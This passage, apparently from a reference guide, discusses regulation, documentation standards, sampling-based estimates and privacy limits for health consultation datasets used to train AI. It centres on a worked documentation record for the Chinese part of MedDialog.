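In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat patients can count as a medical device, and the maker of a riskier device usually needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. In 2021, the FDA and British and Canadian regulators jointly issued a set of principles, one of which is that datasets should represent the intended patients. Arora and colleagues reported in 2023 that the FDA asked for demographic information where available but set no minimum for any group.

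The FDA's draft guidance from January 2025 is more specific. It recommends that makers explain how they collected their data, compare the patients in the data with the intended users and report results for subgroups defined by traits such as age and sex. FDA guidance is not binding, but a company that ignores it risks questions and delays.

A 2024 US federal rule required companies selling certified health-record software to give hospitals details about the data behind their predictive tools, including how well that data represented patients. In December 2025, the federal health department proposed removing that requirement. But a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets, including where the data came from and whether it contains personal information.

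### What reaches a scraped dataset or a general chatbot

Most of these rules apply to products, so they affect a public dataset only indirectly:

| Rule | A scraped consultation dataset | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 10 | Only when a developer uses it for a high-risk system | Only if its maker intends a high-risk use |
| AI Act, training summary | May appear in a model developer's summary | Yes, through the underlying model |
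| FDA review and guidance | Only as part of a device maker's evidence | Only if its maker intends a medical use |
| California's disclosure law | Only through the AI developer's summary | Yes, if Californians can use it |
| European quality label | No, unless a national body offers the dataset | No |

How strictly a chatbot is regulated depends largely on its developer's stated intention. A company that presents its chatbot as a general assistant and says it is not for diagnosis can usually avoid the strictest rules, even though a third of American adults use chatbots for health and ask much the same questions they might ask a regulated product. The rules that do apply to general chatbots cover the source of the training text but include little about which patients it describes.

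Privacy law can apply to the people who scraped the data. European law gives health information special protection, and *TEDI* (2025), a paper on comparing dataset documentation, cites research describing an "irreconcilable tension" between scraping and privacy laws. A detailed Datasheet does not make unlawful collection lawful. It may even be evidence against the people who wrote it, which gives some of them a reason to write less.

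### Objections to documentation

The most common complaint about documentation standards is the work they require. Alderman and colleagues accept that small teams may struggle to find the time and money, and want funders to pay for the work. Teams also don't have to meet every recommendation, as long as they say which ones they missed and why. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, concede that full implementation could be expensive for health systems, but argue that leaving the gaps unreported may worsen care for those most in need. Much of the burden also depends on how much a team tries to document. Readers would learn more about a consultation dataset from a few simple counts, of ages, exclusions and proxy questions, than from many pages on its maintenance.

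A lack of incentives is harder to overcome. Heinke and colleagues know of no career or funding rewards for documentation, and the people who write it usually don't know the people who benefit from it. Laws and Cockburn report that British and Australian regulators and Britain's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the STANDING Together recommendations, but this is much weaker than requiring them. NeurIPS's rule on Croissant files suggests that conferences and journals can change habits faster, because researchers want to publish.

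Documentation may also bring a dataset more users. When Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) added detailed descriptions to 42 popular AI models on Hugging Face that had little or none, downloads tended to rise. The study covered popular models rather than datasets, so it is only weak evidence about datasets. Article 10 could create a stronger incentive to document once it applies, since a developer who has to prove that its data suit its patients will prefer a dataset that comes with the figures to do so.

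The most serious objection is that disclosing a gap in the data does not fix it. If a Datasheet states that the training data contain few 80-year-olds, an 80-year-old still gets no better advice. Getting the proportions right may not help either. Arora and colleagues point out that a dataset can match an ethnic group's share of the census population, but if doctors misdiagnose members of that group more often, a model will learn the mistakes.

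Knowing about a fault sometimes leads to a repair. Alderman and colleagues cite an American algorithm that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how much care they needed. Because the health system had spent too little on Black patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. Once researchers had found the cause, the developers could change what the algorithm predicted. However, the researchers found the cause by auditing the algorithm's results, and a description of the training data might not have revealed it.

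To address this objection, the recommendations call for developers to report results for each group and a plan to manage the risks. They don't set a limit on acceptable gaps between groups or require anyone to withdraw a product. Alderman and colleagues also decline to endorse technical methods for evening out a model's results between groups, because researchers still disagree about whether these methods are valid. The obvious repair for a dataset with too few older patients is to collect more of their cases, which requires funding.

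## A worked documentation record for a consultation dataset

The most useful documentation for a consultation dataset fits in one table. The example below, for the Chinese part of MedDialog, was written for this reference without the involvement of the dataset's curators. It borrows items from the Healthsheet and the STANDING Together recommendations, but it also distinguishes the person asking from the patient.

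Each entry has one of three labels. "Reported" means the curators, Zeng and colleagues, give the information in their conference paper. "Inferred" means the entry is based on Wang and colleagues' study of the whole Haodf platform, so it holds for MedDialog only if MedDialog's conversations resemble the rest of the platform's. "Unknown" means neither source contains the information.

| Field | Entry | Error it prevents |
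|---|---|---|
| Size and unit | Reported: 3,407,494 conversations. Unknown: number of patients | Counting one patient with ten conversations as ten patients |
| Intended target population | Reported: future users of "virtual doctors". Unknown: which ages, regions or illnesses | Choosing afterwards whichever population the data happen to fit |
| Losses at each selection step | Reported: every conversation has at least two messages. Inferred: Haodf had 40.5 million consultations in 2008–2022, so most are missing. Unknown: losses at each step | Taking the cases that remain for all the cases there were |
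| Asker's age and sex | Unknown | Recording a mother's age as her baby's |
| Patient's age and sex | Reported: varied, no counts. Inferred: 13.6% under 5, 11.7% aged 5–19, 45.6% aged 20–39, 19.9% aged 40–59, 9.2% aged 60 or over; 57% female | Assuming that a large dataset has many patients of every age |
| Proxy questions | Inferred: at least 13.6%, because children under 5 can't write their own. Unknown: the full share, with no measurement reported | Assuming that a symptom is absent because a relative didn't mention it |
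| Topics by age | Reported: 172 specialties, no ages. Inferred: see the next table | Taking many specialties for many kinds of patient |
| Patient's region | Reported: 31 provincial-level regions. Unknown: shares | Using the location of the doctor's hospital as the patient's home |
| Language | Reported: Chinese | Assuming that results carry over to other languages |
| Price | Inferred: median 49 yuan, with the middle half between 15 and 100 | Expecting a free chatbot to attract the same patients |
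| Period | Reported: 2010–2020. Unknown: conversations per year | Teaching a model outdated advice as if it were current |
| Who answered | Reported: doctors. Inferred: 76% of replies from doctors with senior titles, 92% from doctors at top-tier hospitals | Treating specialists' replies as typical of all doctors |
| Missing data | Reported: the doctor's diagnosis is optional. Unknown: how often each part is blank, and what happened to the patients | Reading a blank as "no" |
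| Filters | Reported: consecutive messages from one person merged into one. Unknown: any others | Overlooking a symptom that got worse between two messages |
| Groups too small to test | Inferred: most illnesses in patients aged 60 or over, in a random test of 10,000 | Mistaking chance for a difference between groups |
| Consent and permission | Unknown | Assuming that anyone may reuse whatever a website displays |
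| Uses supported | Reported: training models to write replies. Inferred: studying common complaints on Haodf | Rejecting data that suit a modest purpose |
| Uses not supported | Inferred: estimating how common a disease is. Unknown: whether the data suit emergency triage | Giving unsafe advice to patients whom the data barely cover |

### Weak points in the entries

The inferred ages are a reasonable first guess, because Haodf's age mix changed little from year to year. But Zeng and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at 3.4 million conversations from a much larger archive. Between 2008 and 2022, Haodf had about 3.7 million consultations for patients aged 60 or over, which is more than all the conversations in MedDialog. On the platform's figures alone, the dataset could therefore have a far larger share of old people than Haodf, or hardly any.

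The inferred price is probably too high, since fees on Haodf rose over those years and MedDialog stops in 2020. The dataset also seems to contain little from 2020. Yan and Liu (2026), in *Context-Aware Classification and Grading of Sensitive Information in Online Conversational Health Data*, count 69,550 cases in that year's file, about 2% of the total if they used the same version. The file may cover only a few months, since He and colleagues posted the first preprint about the dataset in April 2020. The example on the Hugging Face card comes from a file named "2020.txt". If the other files are also named by year, anyone with the raw data could quickly fill in the missing counts per year.

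The gap in the target population matters more. Zeng and colleagues open their paper with the benefits of telemedicine for people in medically under-served places, such as rural areas. If a "virtual doctor" should help these people, the most important figure is how many of the patients live in such places, and a list of 31 regions doesn't provide it.

The lack of patient identifiers also affects testing. Zeng and colleagues put 80% of the conversations in a training set and 10% in a test set, without splitting any conversation between them. However, a patient who consulted a doctor more than once could appear in both sets, and so could a doctor who habitually phrases advice the same way. A model might score well partly because its training data included the same people. Yan and Liu report that each record includes the hospital and department, so a developer could reserve some hospitals for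 testing, which would at least separate most of the doctors.

Some missing data are easy to overlook. In the curators' example of the baby with red eyes, the doctor says the picture isn't very clear. MedDialog contains only text, so a model trained on this exchange gets the diagnosis without the picture the doctor saw.

### Topics by age, and the groups too small to test

Wang and colleagues' counts give the number of cases to expect in a random sample of 10,000 conversations:

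| Topic | Under 20 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respiratory infection or fever | 455 | 744 | 309 | 110 |
| Skin diseases | 261 | 468 | 101 | 36 |
| Bones and joints | 128 | 270 | 194 | 94 |
| Heart problems | 70 | 80 | 86 | 71 |
| Pneumonia | 62 | 101 | 41 | 13 |
| Depression or anxiety | 21 | 51 | 17 | 6 |
| Gout | 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |

If a model's scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, it takes about 100 cases to estimate a group's average to within 5 points. Among patients aged 60 or over, only respiratory infection or fever has that many cases, and the other 17 topics that Wang and colleagues counted have fewer.

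MedDialog itself is large enough, since its test set of 340,755 conversations should contain about 200 in which someone aged 60 or over has depression or anxiety. These are hard to find because the records have no age field. A team that read conversations at random would need to read about 172,000 to find 100. If it first searched for conversations about depression or anxiety, about 6% of the results should concern patients in this age group, so reading about 1,600 would be enough. The search would miss patients who describe only poor sleep or a lack of appetite, and the team should note this in the record.

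### Estimating a missing share from 400 conversations

A team can estimate most of the unknown shares by reading a random sample. It numbers every conversation in one version of the dataset and has a program draw 400 at random, since the first 400 in the file might all come from the same year or department. Two readers then independently label who is asking, whose health the question concerns, and the patient's age band and sex. They also note whether the text states each answer or they inferred it, and they discuss any disagreements.

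The usual 95% margin of error for a share p in a sample of n conversations is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The margin is largest when p is 50%. With 400 conversations, that margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. If 14% of the questions are proxy questions, the margin is 3.4 points, and for a group that makes up 2% of the dataset, it is 1.4 points. These figures would be almost the same if MedDialog were ten times as large. Halving a margin takes four times as many conversations, or 1,600.

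The 5-point margin applies only to shares of the whole dataset. A sample of 400 with Haodf's age mix would include about 37 patients aged 60 or over, so the share of proxy questions among them would have a margin of up to 16 points. Reducing that to 10 points would take a sample of about 1,050. A sample can also miss a rare group. If none of the 400 conversations concerns a newborn, the share of such conversations in the whole dataset is probably below 3/400, or 0.75%, but in a dataset of 3.4 million that could still be 25,000 conversations.

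Unclear messages can cause more uncertainty than sampling. Chinese sentences often omit the subject, so "coughing for three days" could describe the asker or anyone else. Suppose the readers find 220 questions from patients themselves, 100 proxy questions and 80 that they can't classify. The proxy share in the sample is between 25% and 45%, depending on the unclear cases. With the sampling margin, the range for the whole dataset is about 21% to 50%. Reading more conversations would hardly narrow this range. The team could drop the 80 unclear cases and report 31%, but that figure assumes proxy questions are as common among the unclear messages as among the clear ones.

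A language model could label all 3.4 million conversations, but it would need a carefully written prompt. *SpeechMedAssist* (2026), a paper on spoken medical consultations, includes a prompt for inferring a patient's sex and age group from a conversation. The prompt sensibly allows the answer "Unknown", but its youngest age group is "Adolescent", so the baby with red eyes would have no correct category. It also tells the model to infer age from conditions such as osteoporosis. These labels would make a table of topics by age unreliable, because every patient with osteoporosis would be counted as old by assumption.

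The 400 conversations that people have read can be used to correct the model's count:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If the model flags 18% of all conversations as proxy questions, detects 70% of the real ones and wrongly flags 3% of the others, the true share is (0.18 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03), or about 22%. The detection and false alarm rates are also uncertain because they come from the same 400 conversations, so the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, almost the same as the readers' own count would have. A model this accurate therefore adds little to the readers' count when estimating the overall share. It is more useful for finding likely examples of a rare group, such as older patients with depression, for people to check.

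### Privacy limits on what to publish

A detailed table can reveal something about individuals if some of its cells count only a few people. Under ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), American researchers who use data from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, may not publish any count from 1 to 10, or any figures from which a reader could work out such a count. Zeros are allowed.

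The policy gives the example of 2,690 patients who had a procedure, of whom 94 were aged 80–84 and six were 85 or over. Hiding only the six doesn't work, because a reader can subtract the other age bands from the total. The researchers can hide the 94 as well, or merge the two bands into one of 100 patients aged 80 and over. Percentages can also reveal a small count, since 4% of 200 patients is eight people. The rule covers excluded cases too, so if a filter removed seven conversations, the record should combine that count with another filter's.

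MedDialog's curators don't have to follow this rule, but they would lose little detail by doing so. At Haodf's rates, a table of all 24 topics in four broad age bands would have about 11 conversations in its smallest cell, assisted reproduction at 60 or over. Splitting that cell by sex would leave about six women and five men, and the curators would have to hide both numbers. A small dataset would lose more, because the hidden or merged cells are likely to be the very old or the newborns, whom developers most need to know about. Its curators can still report "10 or fewer" cases for a hidden group, so that developers know it is too small to test. They also need to mask a second cell if readers could work out the hidden number from a total.

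Ages in individual records are a harder problem. Yan and Liu summarise a Chinese national guide that ranks health data from level 1 (public) to level 5, which includes confirmed HIV. It puts ages and consultation dates at level 3, for use by an authorised project team. The guide mainly concerns hospital records and has little on online conversations, but it suggests a sensible division in which anyone can see the totals and only approved researchers can see each patient's age.

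The American health department, HHS, is more permissive about ages. Under the simpler of its two methods for removing identifiers, a hospital can keep ages up to 89 and must group older patients as "90 or older". It must also remove the names of places smaller than a state and reduce dates to the year. The rules bind healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors rather than people who scrape websites, but Liu and colleagues could have used this method for MedDG, keeping the ages and removing only the telephone numbers and addresses.

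The exact date is of little use to the model, and removing it also makes it safer to keep a baby's age, which is necessary input. "Three weeks old" together with the day of the consultation gives the baby's birthday to within a few days, but with only the year it reveals very little.

HHS also counts web addresses as identifiers, and MedDialog's raw records contain the address of every consultation. These addresses would let researchers look up the missing ages, but they also let anyone else find the patient's page. The curators could look up the ages themselves, publish the totals and replace each address with a random code. HHS permits such codes if they aren't derived from information about the person and the holder keeps the key secret. The curators could still use the key to find a conversation if a patient asked them to delete it.

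Removing names and addresses doesn't make a conversation anonymous. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search the web to identify people from online profiles that contained no names or links. The agents correctly identified 226 of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, for $1 to $4 per profile. These users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to find than most. A short consultation also contains fewer clues than years of comments. But a parent who describes a child's rare disease to a doctor may describe it elsewhere under their own name. In such cases, curators could replace the city with a region and the exact age with an age range, or release the conversation only to approved researchers.

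### Consent from askers and the relatives they describe

As Alderman and colleagues recommend, the documentation should state if patients didn't agree to the use of their data, or if nobody knows whether they did. The Hugging Face card doesn't mention consent and lists the licence as unknown. It quotes the terms of iCliniq and HealthCareMagic, the sources of MedDialog's English part, and both sites prohibit scraping. For the Chinese part, it states only that Haodf owns the copyright. A platform's permission would allow copying but wouldn't show that the patients had agreed.

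Relatives are the hardest case. HHS's method removes the identifiers of relatives and household members as well as the patient's. This protects a father whose son gives his name, but it doesn't show whether the father agreed. Yan and Liu plan to test whether models can distinguish "I have tested positive" from "My mother has tested positive". A model that can do this could help curators find conversations about relatives.

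Curators can't realistically contact every relative in 3.4 million conversations, but they can accept deletion requests from the patient as well as the asker, and check before each release that the original page is still public. Neither measure removes copies that people have already downloaded or affects models already trained on them. For conversations about another adult's confirmed HIV or similarly sensitive illness, restricting access from the start is safer. Deleting every question about an adult relative would protect more people, but restricted access keeps the frailest patients in the data for researchers who agree not to identify anyone.

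### Three statements of use

A developer who has read the record could soundly write:

> Researchers can use MedDialog's Chinese conversations to train a model to answer typed health questions in everyday language. The conversations come from people who consulted doctors on Haodf between 2010 and 2020. The patients' ages are unknown.

This names a purpose and a source, and it makes no promise about how well the model will serve anyone. The next statement is too strong:

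> The 3.4 million conversations come from patients of all ages in 31 regions, which removes population bias. The model is therefore suitable for patients throughout China.

It resembles the curators' own claim that diversity "greatly minimizes population biases", but the dataset leaves out everyone who never consulted a doctor on Haodf. Whether the model suits older patients also depends on its results for them, which the statement doesn't mention. A corrected version needs a separate test for each age group (the scores here are invented):

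> The developers trained the model on 3.4 million conversations from Haodf, where patients are younger than China's population as a whole. Doctors graded its advice on 100 Haodf questions from each of four age bands. The advice averaged 71 points out of 100 for patients aged 20–39 and 58 for those aged 60 or over, each give or take about 5 points. The developers do not recommend the model for patients aged 60 or over and have not tested it on people who don't consult doctors online.
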